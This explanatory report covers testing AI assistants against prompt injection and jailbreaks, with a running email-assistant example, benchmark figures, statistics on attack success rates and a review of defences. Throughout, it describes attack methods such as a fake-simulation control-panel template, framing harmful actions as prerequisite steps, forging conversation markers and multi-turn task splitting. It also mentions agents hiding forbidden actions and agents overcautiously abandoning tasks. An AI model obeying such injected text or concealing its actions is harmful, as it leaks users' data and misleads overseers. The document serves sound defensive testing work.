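Contestants succeeded at least once against every model. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Outside a pilot round, contestants succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and against Opus 4.5 in 13. More capable models were not reliably safer. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more, since attack success rates differed widely between models with similar scores on a difficult science test.

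The concealment rule makes these figures lower than the rate at which agents did harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the forbidden action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those its reply also satisfied the judge. For Opus 4.5 that share was only about 24%, which implies that it took the forbidden action in around 2% of attempts, four times its published rate. Ruth's company loses its price agreements whether or not the assistant mentions it, so its tester should report the forbidden action and its concealment separately.

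For every model, successful attacks rose roughly in step with attempts, so even a low success rate adds up when an attacker keeps trying. Contestants reused whatever worked, and the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so an attack with a few words changed counted as new. The rise therefore does not mean that contestants kept having new ideas. One template, which told the model it was inside a simulation and presented a fake control panel, accounted for 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

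Dziemian and colleagues tested how well attacks transfer by rerunning 2,679 successful ones on all the models. The 44 of these attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Those that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on other weak models but never on Opus 4.5. An attacker could therefore develop an attack against a strong model and expect it to work on the model inside Ruth's assistant. Her tester can also try attacks that have already broken a stronger model.

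Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. Contestants read the whole conversation before writing their text, knew the exact tool call they had to produce, and saw which tools the agent had already used. A stranger who emails Ruth would have to guess that the price agreements exist and what the assistant can do with them. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any filters they normally run around their models.

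The argument is sound for attackers who can send only one message and see no reply, although the published rates exclude harm that the agent disclosed. The argument does not cover an attacker who emails Ruth, studies the assistant's reply and writes again.

### Fixed lists, automated attackers and people

Replaying a fixed list of known attacks is the cheapest way to test. The tester can run the attacks automatically after every change and, because they stay the same, compare this month's result with last month's. These static attacks find weaknesses that somebody has already described.

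A good score on a list of attacks can mean very little. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their methods to each one. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The automated attacks work in a loop. A program proposes hostile texts, tries them, scores the results and uses the most successful texts to write the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrites these texts. In another, training rewards the attacking model for each success.

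Ruth's company might easily adopt two of the defences. Spotlighting uses markers to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Nasr and colleagues measured attack success rates as low as 1% when they tested these defences against a benchmark's static attacks. Their search then found attacks that worked more than 95% of the time against both. Many presented the harmful action as a step the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, so reminding the model of the user's request did not help. The attack success rate against a third defence, a model that its developers had trained on examples of attacks, rose from 2% to 96%.

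This is a demanding standard. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, however much effort it took, so they gave the attacker plenty of computing power. When they attacked filters, they also showed it the filter's confidence in each verdict. The stranger who emails Ruth gets no such help. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, who probably send most of the hostile mail she will receive. But their result means that a near-zero score on a fixed list is not evidence that a determined attacker will fail.

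More recent models show a similar gap. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, on 7,826 harmful requests. The static attacks disguised each request in six ways, for example by encoding it, splitting it into pieces or wrapping it in a role-play. Of nearly 47,000 attempts on each model, 0.17% succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. The strongest adaptive attack was a tree search, in which another model writes several versions of a request, drops the least promising and rewrites the rest based on the target's answers. It succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5.

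The static percentages are shares of all attempts, with each disguise counted as a separate attempt, while the search percentages are shares of requests. The gap remains after correcting for this difference. Even if each of the 80 static successes against Opus 4.8 had involved a different request, they would cover only about 1% of the requests.

Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under tree search is less certain. Across the tree search and a simpler persuasion attack, Fable 5 gave no answer to 44% of prompts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. When the models did answer tree-search prompts, the attack succeeded about equally often, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8.

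An attack can succeed without feedback. When Franco later tested Fable 5.1, rewording a request once, persuasively, worked 7.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for Fable 5. The later round used a newer attacking model, which may explain part of the increase. Still, testing with only a fixed list of encodings and role-plays would have missed this weakness.

Automated attackers cost more than lists, though how much more varies enormously. Nasr and colleagues describe a well-known method that makes 256,000 queries (512 at each of 500 steps) to tune a string of only 20 tokens. Franco abandoned one set of attacks on Fable 5.1 because of the expense. But most of the successes in that study came within the first one or two rounds of rewriting, so a company with a modest budget can find much of what a company with a larger budget would.

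Automated attackers also need a way to tell when they have succeeded, and models are unreliable judges of this. Franco sent every apparent success to five models from different companies and counted it only if at least four agreed that the answer was harmful. For one kind of attack on Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed only 15.5% of the apparent successes. Some replies opened with a refusal and then supplied the harmful material, so a judge who read only the opening would have misjudged them. Ruth's tester can check more reliably whether a leak happened by using the mail record, and needs a reader's judgement only on what the assistant told her.

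People are the most expensive attackers and, in the evidence so far, the most inventive. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the participants together broke every one, while automated search broke 69%. The comparison is not quite fair because it sets hundreds of people against one program, and the models that write automated attacks have improved since it was made in 2025. In the Arena, the 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity, which suggests that a few skilled and persistent people may find most of what a crowd would.

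For Ruth's company, the sensible plan is to replay a fixed list of attacks after each change, run an adaptive attacker before release and after major changes, and hire a few good testers to test the actions that would do the most damage. Nasr and colleagues advise telling human testers how the defences work. A real attacker may well find this out, and testers who aren't told will spend paid hours working it out.

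### When the user is the attacker

The user is the attacker in Franco's jailbreaks but the victim in a prompt injection. This affects the whole design of a test, because a dishonest employee can type directly to the assistant, see its replies and try again, without having to hide the attack from another user.

Tests of misuse have often consisted of one harmful request, which a model either carries out or refuses. Real misuse can be more gradual. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) presents STING, a system that spreads a harmful task over a conversation. One model invents a harmless-looking character and divides the task into steps. If the task is to make and publish a fake video of two politicians, for instance, the character might be a radio host who first asks for a summary of what listeners say they heard. A second model plays the character and talks to the agent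 under test. A third checks for refusals, and a fourth decides whether the agent has completed the current step. After a refusal, STING tries a different approach. It can try up to ten plans, each lasting up to ten turns.

The test set had 176 prompts, made from 44 harmful tasks each worded in four ways. The scores below measure how far the agent got with each task, based on hand-written checks such as whether it used the right tools in the right order.

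| Model | Score with one request | Score with STING | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 72.7 | 107% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 32.3 | 102% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 61.8 | 98% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 34.1 | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 50.9 | 11% |

For three of the five models, a test with single requests found only about half of the harmful work that the agent would do. Some of the increase with STING must come from extra chances, because Talokar and colleagues compared the best result from up to ten plans with the result of one request. But extra chances can't explain all of it. An older multi-turn method designed for chatbots scored lower than the single request on every model, even with up to five plans, while STING scored nearly as well with five plans as with ten. A comparison with ten rewordings of the single request would have better separated the effect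 of extra chances from the effect of STING's method.

Talokar and colleagues also ran the attacks in six other languages. Earlier studies of chatbots found that models were easier to jailbreak in languages with less training data, but these agents showed no such consistent pattern.

How much of this testing a company needs depends on who its users are. Ruth and her colleagues log in under their own names, and an employee who wanted to steal the price agreements could open the folder directly, so testing with hostile e-mail is more urgent for them. Anyone on the internet can use a retailer's refund assistant, so its testers have to take patient, dishonest customers at least as seriously as hostile e-mail. Neither kind of test can replace the other, because a model that refuses a user's harmful request may still follow a harmless-looking instruction in a document.

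### Results that don't carry over to the product

Published attacks become less useful for testing over time, because developers train new models to resist them and attackers switch to others. Public lists can also leave out the more dangerous attacks on purpose. The Arena's organisers publicly released 95 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen but did not work on any closed model, and gave the more dangerous material only to developers and government institutes. That was a responsible choice, but a company that runs those 95 attacks against an assistant built on a closed model should expect them to fail even if the assistant is vulnerable to other attacks.

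Unrealistic tasks can distort a result in either direction. In the Arena, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against coding agents and 4.8% of the time against assistants with tools. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that realism explains some of the difference, because they built the coding scenarios from genuine transcripts, while a language model generated some of the tool results in the others. A simulation can also hide harm. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), an environment simulated by a language model cannot reproduce every effect on the outside world. For example, if the simulated calendar in Ruth's test doesn't send invitations to guests, the tester will never see a price agreement leave as a meeting attachment.

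The most common shortcut is probably to test the bare model, or to rely on somebody else's test of it. Franco's study left out the filters, system prompts and monitoring that a finished product adds, all of which would lower the success rates. The size of the effect is hard to guess. When Talokar and colleagues added a short safety instruction to Qwen3-Next's system prompt, the model's score on harmful tasks fell by about 37% on average across seven languages, while its score on harmless ones fell by about 6%. A filter made to detect jailbreaks and injections cut the harmful score by less than 4% in every language. The product can also be less secure than the bare model, because each connector and shared folder gives an attacker another place to write.

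*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that anyone reporting such a result also state the versions of the model and the surrounding software, the agent's permissions, how much computing it could use, and exactly which inputs the test treated as untrusted. Anyone reporting on Ruth's assistant would note, for example, that the tester attacked through e-mail and calendar invitations but not through the suppliers' shared folders.

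## Reading an attack success rate

Suppose Ruth's tester sends the assistant 1,000 hostile messages and two of them get it to leak the price agreements. The attack success rate is 0.2%. An attacker who fails can try again, so the company also needs to know how often attackers succeed over repeated attempts. Testers measure this with ASR@k, the share of targets that an attacker breaks at least once in *k* attempts. A target is usually one scenario, such as an assistant that can read the price agreements and receives a hostile e-mail.

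### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to get from a single-attempt rate to ASR@k is to assume that every attempt has the same probability *p* of success, whatever happened before. All *k* attempts then fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{ASR@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

For a rate of 0.2% and 15 attempts, this gives 3.0%.

Published results are usually lower than the formula predicts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes the company's tests of the new model. It includes results for Opus 5, its predecessor Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a Gray Swan benchmark of attacks written by contestants. For older models, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives three figures from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its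 graphical interface, without safeguards. The prediction in the table applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

| Model | One attempt | Attempts (*k*) | Predicted ASR@k | Measured ASR@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
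| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula gives too high a figure because some scenarios are harder to break than others. If one scenario in ten breaks on 20% of attempts and the other nine never break, the average rate is 2%, and the formula gives an ASR@15 of 26%. The true figure is just under 10%, because only one of the ten scenarios can be broken.

The same thing happens whenever the rates differ. If scenario *i* has its own rate $p_i$, the correct figure for *m* scenarios is

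$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

The curve $1-(1-p)^k$ is concave (its second derivative, $-k(k-1)(1-p)^{k-2}$, is never positive). It climbs steeply and then flattens because a scenario counts only once, however many attempts break it. For any concave curve, the average of its values is at most its value at the average, a rule known as Jensen's inequality. Putting the average rate into the formula therefore overstates ASR@k, and the overstatement can grow as the scenarios differ more.

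Anthropic's July test of computer use is an extreme case. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios and succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.54% of attempts, or about 15 of 2,800. All the successes were in one scenario, whereas the formula predicts that 200 attempts at a 0.54% success rate would break about nine of the 14. In that one scenario, the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time. At that rate, 30 attempts would have a 90% chance of at least one success.

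This information is more useful to a company than the average. If Ruth's assistant follows hostile text only when it arrives in a calendar invitation, the developers know what to fix. Until they fix it, an attacker who has discovered that invitations work can succeed more often than the low average suggests.

The figures for Opus 4.5 also suggest a split between targets that can be broken fairly easily and targets that rarely or never break. They clearly don't fit a model in which all targets are equally weak. If 63% of the targets broke on 7.5% of attempts and the rest never broke, the success rates for one, ten and 100 attempts would be 4.7%, 34.0% and 63%, very close to the published ones. Other mixtures might fit these three numbers as well, and the remaining 37% may just be very hard to break.

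The 78.6% attack success rate for Opus 4.6 matches 11 scenarios out of 14. Anthropic's later tests of computer use had 14 scenarios, and if this one did too, the model resisted all 200 attempts in three of them. Safeguards reduced the rate to 57.1%, which matches eight out of 14. With 14 scenarios, each would be worth about seven percentage points, so the decimal places suggest more precision than the test had.

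Rounding can account for small gaps. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives a success rate of 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for 15 attempts, where the formula predicts 1.5%. But the card's raw counts add up to five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. With that rate, the formula predicts 1.0% and the gap disappears. Opus 5's 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, which puts the prediction between 2.2% and 3.7%. The gap for Opus 5 may therefore be tiny, while the gaps for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are too large for rounding to explain.

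Attempts can also affect each other. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts for a given scenario, and one who keeps rewording a bad idea does worse. Testers should therefore measure ASR@k directly, over as many attempts as a real attacker might make, instead of calculating it from a single-attempt rate.

### When no attack succeeds

In July Anthropic also tested Opus 5 in 129 scenarios in which the model used a web browser and a page contained hostile instructions. No attack worked with the strongest protections on. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, is a strong claim to base on this result, although the article adds that 3.7% of attempts succeeded without those protections.

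A test with no successes still allows for a true rate above zero. If the rate is *p*, then *n* independent trials all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 129 scenarios the bound is about 2.3%. A tester needs about 3,000 trials without a success to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

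Anthropic made ten attempts in each scenario, but it is safer to calculate the bound from the number of scenarios than from the number of attempts. A scenario that resists the first attempt will probably resist the others, so counting all 1,290 attempts as separate trials would probably make the bound too low, at 0.23%. The 2.3% bound applies to the share of similar scenarios that would break within ten attempts.

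Even this bound assumes that future attacks will resemble a random draw from the same source as the test attacks, but an attacker has no reason to choose at random. Suppose one wording in 10,000 reliably works on Ruth's assistant. A tester who tries 3,000 wordings at random will probably find nothing and can correctly report a rate below 0.1%. An attacker who finds the wording that works will send only that one and succeed nearly every time.

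The September card shows how much an attack success rate depends on the attacker. Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through training, succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts to inject instructions into Opus 5's coding tasks. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against the same model in the same 40 scenarios. Both versions had trained on those scenarios, an advantage that Anthropic notes real attackers usually lack. The higher rate is therefore a poor forecast of ordinary attacks, but it shows that 2.68% was not an upper limit.

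The browser attacks in the September card have the opposite limitation. Testers developed them against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then ran them on newer ones. Fable 5.1 with full protections resisted them in all 110 scenarios, which is good evidence that it resists attacks developed against an older model, but weaker evidence that it would resist attacks designed for it.

Reflection, a company that publishes its models' weights, tested its model Beam with hostile instructions in tool results (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues, *Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). With a defensive instruction in the prompt, Beam resisted all 560 attacks in one of the tests. The researchers warn that a measured attack success rate of 0.00% does not mean the true rate is zero. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 0.5%, but every attack used the same template, so the bound applies only to that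 template.

### Errors in judging

All these figures depend on correct decisions about which attacks worked. When successes are rare, a judge's mistakes can easily outnumber them. If the true rate is *p*, and the judge recognises a share *s* of the real successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of the failures, the measured rate is

$$m = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

If the true attack success rate is 0.5%, and a judge catches every success but wrongly flags 1% of failures as successes, the measured rate will be about 1.5%. In 10,000 attempts, there would be 50 real successes and about 100 false ones, so two-thirds of the reported successes would be mistakes.

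Many judges are less accurate than that. The language model judge in *AVISE*'s 25-case jailbreak test (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) was right 92% of the time. If such a judge is wrong 8% of the time in each direction, a true success rate of 40% will be measured as 41.6%, which is close enough for most purposes. But a true rate of 0.5% will be measured as 8.4%, and about 19 in 20 of the reported successes will be false. A judge that is adequate for testing an easily jailbroken model can therefore be useless for testing one that resists most attacks.

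The correct label for a model's answer can be hard to establish. Abdulhamid and colleagues asked people to sort 600 of their models' answers to chat requests into categories such as refusal and redirection. Agreement between the people was 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, rising to 0.8 when refusals and redirections counted as one category. The language model that judged the same answers matched the majority of people 91.5% of the time.

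A tester who knows *s* and *f* can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$p = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

This correction works poorly for rare events. If the tester's estimate of *f* is off by half a percentage point, the corrected rate is off by about the same amount, which in this example is as large as the true rate.

Reading every reported success is usually better. At a measured rate of 1.5%, a test with 1,000 attempts produces only 15 transcripts to read. Reading them removes the false successes but doesn't find real ones the judge missed, so the tester should also read a sample of the other transcripts.

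### From a rate to a number of incidents

Suppose that 1,000 hostile messages a month get past the company's spam filter and into inboxes that the assistant reads. The expected number of incidents is the number of messages multiplied by the success rate. At the single-attempt rates from July, that is two a month for Opus 5, five for Opus 4.8 and 31 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This multiplication is valid even if the attempts are not independent, but independence affects when the incidents happen. If incidents were independent and averaged two a month, about one month in seven would have none. But attackers often send the same message to many people, and Anthropic warns that one e-mail sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarises it. The company might see nothing for a year and then have dozens of leaks in a morning, so an average of two a month would be a bad guide to how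 many staff it needs to deal with them.

The estimate also depends on how closely the test attacks resemble the hostile mail. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models, and most hostile mail will be cruder, so two incidents a month is probably too high for ordinary bulk mail. It may be far too low for an attacker who studies this company and writes to Ruth repeatedly. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* similarly warns that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in a real product.

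The attack success rate also depends on how the assistant carries out its tasks. Fable 5.1's overall rate of 1.0% within 15 attempts combines 4.1% when it operated a computer through the graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it called tools directly. Ruth's assistant sends mail by calling a tool, so the overall rate probably overstates the risk. It would understate the risk for an assistant that opens the mail program and clicks on messages.

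### Comparing models

The September card also has the broadest comparison between developers. In Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 6.5% against Fable 5. The lowest rate for another developer's model was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Differences this large are probably real. But Anthropic published the comparison on 1 September 2026, so it leaves out OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released two days later, and Google's newer Gemini 4 models.

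The conditions were not quite equal either. Gray Swan ran the Claude models with Anthropic's standard filters for dangerous requests but without its protections against prompt injection. Anthropic understands that other developers' models ran as publicly available, with whatever safeguards they include. Anthropic also left out models that contestants had attacked directly, since attacks made for a particular model tend to work better on it. That is reasonable, because including those models would have put them at an unfair disadvantage.

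Opus 5's attack success rate of 4.8% in September can't be compared with its 2.0% in July, because in between the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks and the testers switched on the filters. The increase therefore doesn't show that Opus 5 got worse. For the same reason, a buyer can't compare Fable 5.1's September figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 20.0% from July.

A different attacker can even change how the models rank by attack success rate. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded in the September coding tests when the models wrote out their reasoning before acting. The probes in the last column are Anthropic's checks for hostile instructions in tool results.

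| Model | Earlier Shade attacker | Stronger Shade attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looks more than three times as secure as Fable 5.1 in the first column and much less secure in the second. Sonnet 5 is the most secure until the probes are turned on, when Fable 5.1 becomes more secure. A company that uses the probes should choose by the last column if it expects attackers of that strength.

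The names in the table also don't show which model answered each request. When Anthropic's filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests stops a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Of the requests that were answered, Opus 4.8 handled 95% in the earlier attacker's test and about 64% in the stronger attacker's test. All of the stronger attacker's successes came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so this result doesn't show that Fable 5.1 alone is nearly unbreakable. Customers get both models and the filter together, so the combined rate is the relevant one for them.

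Mistakes in the settings can matter just as much. The July card gave Opus 5 a rate of 0.39% for computer use without written-out reasoning. Gray Swan later found that the reasoning had been on by default in those runs. With reasoning off, the rate in September was 3.57%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect injections resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. That rate is not directly comparable with Fable 5.1's 0.1% because the attacks and tasks were different. OpenAI also used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train Astra and to test it, and had already trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's injections. A model may do better against an attacker it was trained against than against a new one.

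Attack success rates from one test can be a poor guide to results in another, as the three versions of GPT-5.6 show. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's indirect tests, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The order was reversed in Gray Swan's July benchmark, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna.

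Earlier system cards are even harder to compare. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors. OpenAI has since dropped that test because recent models nearly always pass it. VentureBeat also reports that Google's card for Gemini 3 described improvements over previous models but gave no absolute rates. It advises buyers to ask for results broken down by type of task and number of attempts.

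Beam's attack success rate without the defensive instruction was 3.1% in one of Reflection's two tests. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same single-attempt rate in Gray Swan's July benchmark, but the tests were very different. Reflection used one fixed message that posed as the user, while Gray Swan used more than a thousand attacks that had already worked on other models. Gray Swan also tested Beam with Shade, which searched for a successful attack in up to 200 attempts per scenario. Few attempts succeeded, but at least one did in most scenarios. Shade had trained against Claude models, so Abdulhamid and colleagues advise caution in comparing Beam's result with those of other models.

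Reflection's own tests are more useful for comparing the 11 open models it ran under the same conditions. On the same test, the fixed message succeeded 43.4% of the time against Inkling 1T, 32.5% against GPT-OSS-120B and never against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Kimi K3. Nemotron 3 Ultra had a lower rate than Beam, 1.2% compared with 3.1%, partly because it completed fewer tasks in general. When there was no attack, it completed only 61% of its tasks, compared with Beam's 88%. The defensive instruction cut Inkling's rate from 43.4% to 1.1%, a bigger change than most companies could get by switching models, though this result applies only to a message that wasn't written to get around the instruction.

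## Repairing what the tests find

Suppose Ruth's tester finds a calendar invitation that gets the assistant to send the price agreements to an outside address. The model doesn't separate instructions from data, so the developer can't fix this fault by rewriting a line of code, as they could with an SQL injection. The developer can block that exact invitation, but an attacker can reword it. Repairs therefore either make the model less likely to follow hostile text or limit the damage when it does.

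A repair also has to leave the assistant able to work. A model can refuse a jailbreak because the user's request is the problem. But Ruth's request is harmless, and the invitation may contain a meeting time she needs, so the assistant has to ignore the hostile instruction and still use the rest. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how often attacks succeed, and how often the agent completes the user's task with and without an attack.

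The table gives these figures for several repairs. The tests by He and colleagues used a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on AgentDojo, a public set of 97 everyday tasks in e-mail, chat, travel and banking. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced 60 longer tasks and tested several models, including OpenAI's older GPT-4o. The models and attacks differ, so each row can be compared only with the "no repair" row for the same benchmark. CaMeL is a design that limits the model from outside.

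| Repair | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks done under attack | AgentDojo: tasks done, no attack | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks done under attack | AgentDyn: tasks done, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% | 37.8% | 55.5% | 53.3% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 10.0% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% | 27.2% | 20.8% | 60.0% |
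| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% | 27.6% | 52.2% | 55.0% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% | 31.2% | 56.1% | 63.3% |
| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

### Filters

A filter is usually a small separate model that reads each e-mail, document or tool result before the main model does. If it classes the text as an attack, the software typically discards all of it. An attacker who adds a hostile line to a supplier's message then fails to steal anything, but Ruth never gets the supplier's question either. This is why PromptGuard sharply reduces the number of completed tasks during an attack but not at other times.

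PIGuard looks like a good choice on AgentDojo but a poor one on AgentDyn, where an agent using it could do little even with no attacker present. Li and colleagues put harmless instructions in the outside text, such as a checkout page that tells customers to log in first, and PIGuard could not tell them from attacks. Ruth's company should take the AgentDyn result seriously because business mail is full of such instructions ("please use the attached form").

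A filter is fairly easy to re-test because it is a separate component. The tester can run it alone on thousands of hostile messages and a few months of the company's real mail, and count the misses and false alarms. An adaptive attacker should then attack the filter and the assistant together. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that a filter makes the attacker's job harder, because he has to deceive two models, but can't guarantee that he will fail.

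### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching need only a change to the prompt and reduce task completion only slightly, but they offer little protection. One AgentDojo attack, which imitates the markers that separate the parts of a conversation, succeeded 45.7% of the time with spotlighting and 46.2% without it.

The effect also depends on the model. On AgentDyn, spotlighting cut the attack success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11.9% to 3.8%, but the rate against Llama 3.3 70B rose from 11.9% to 14.9%. Ruth's company would have to measure the effect on its own model, include attacks that forge the markers, and measure again when the supplier changes the model. Marking takes little enough effort to be worth trying, but the company shouldn't close a finding in a test report just because it has added marking.

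### Retraining on attacks

Developers can also train the model to ignore attacks. They usually collect the training examples with an automated attacker, a second model that earns a reward each time its text hijacks the target. It seems that a larger collection of successful attacks should produce a safer model.

He and colleagues at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology tested this in November 2026. They ran two published attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on AgentDyn's 560 attack cases. PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.75% of the cases and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection, rewarding it for completing the user's task without doing what the attacker wanted. Then they tried three new kinds of attack on both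 copies in 40 AgentDojo tasks. Two of these attacks could rewrite the hostile text about 250 times per task.

The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of the 40 tasks (47.5%). No attack hijacked the copy trained on the smaller collection in more than 11 tasks (27.5%).

The test was small and deliberately hard. The researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model, so the percentages do not estimate how often attacks would succeed in general. If the two copies were equally vulnerable, chance alone would produce a gap of eight tasks or more roughly one time in ten. He and colleagues also made the comparison with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, and with a training method that has the model imitate recorded good behaviour. The larger collection gave the worse result in three of the four comparisons,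 but outside the main comparison the gaps were only one or two tasks. The experiment is good evidence that more attacks don't guarantee a safer model, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that they make the model less safe.

The likely explanation is that PISmith's collection contained many rewordings of a few techniques. An automated attacker is rewarded as much for repeating a technique as for discovering one. Once it learns to hijack the agent by claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can reuse that claim in task after task. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that their tool could satisfy its check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of versions of one technique may learn to resist only that technique.

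To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each attack worked, leaving out details such as account numbers. They reduced the descriptions to a few dozen basic techniques, and another model graded how fully these techniques explained a set of attacks from elsewhere. The score for RL-Hammer's techniques levelled off at about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 for Qwen3-4B. PISmith's score stopped improving early in its training.

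The researchers' own method, PIPETTE, gives the automated attacker a bonus for new techniques:

$$\text{bonus} = \Phi\,(1-\text{ES})$$

Here $\Phi$ is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed, and ES is the grade, from 0 to 1, for how fully the known techniques explain the attack. A reworded old trick has an ES near 1 and earns almost no bonus. Nonsense earns none because it doesn't work. The software updates the list of known techniques every 25 training steps, so a new trick soon stops earning a bonus too.

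Retraining Qwen3-4B on PIPETTE's collection, with the same reward-based method as before, brought its worst result down to eight tasks out of 40. The collection was the largest of the three, at 8,299 attacks, so size did no harm when the attacks were varied. The explanation still depends on a grading model that nobody has checked against human judgement, and He and colleagues do not claim that narrow coverage accounts for the whole gap.

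PIPETTE also changes how the agent learns to resist attacks. Ordinary retraining grades each run only as a pass or fail, so an agent that ignores the attack but abandons the user's task gets the same score of zero as one that obeys the attacker. Agents may therefore learn to stop whenever something looks suspicious. Llama's completion rate on tasks without an attack fell from 40.2% to 29.9% after reward-based retraining on RL-Hammer's attacks, and to 15.5% after imitation training.

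PIPETTE trains the agent to write out two checks before acting: whether the latest outside text contains an instruction, and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. It also gives credit for individual tokens. During training the developers know which text is hostile, so they can compare how likely the model is to produce a token $y$ when told to ignore that text and when told to obey it:

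$$r(y)=\log\frac{P(y\mid \text{told to ignore})}{P(y\mid \text{told to obey})}$$

Tokens with an above-average score get extra credit and the others lose some. After this training, Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of tasks without an attack, up from 61.9%. On another model, GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE reduced the stronger adaptive attack's successes from 37 of the 40 tasks to four.

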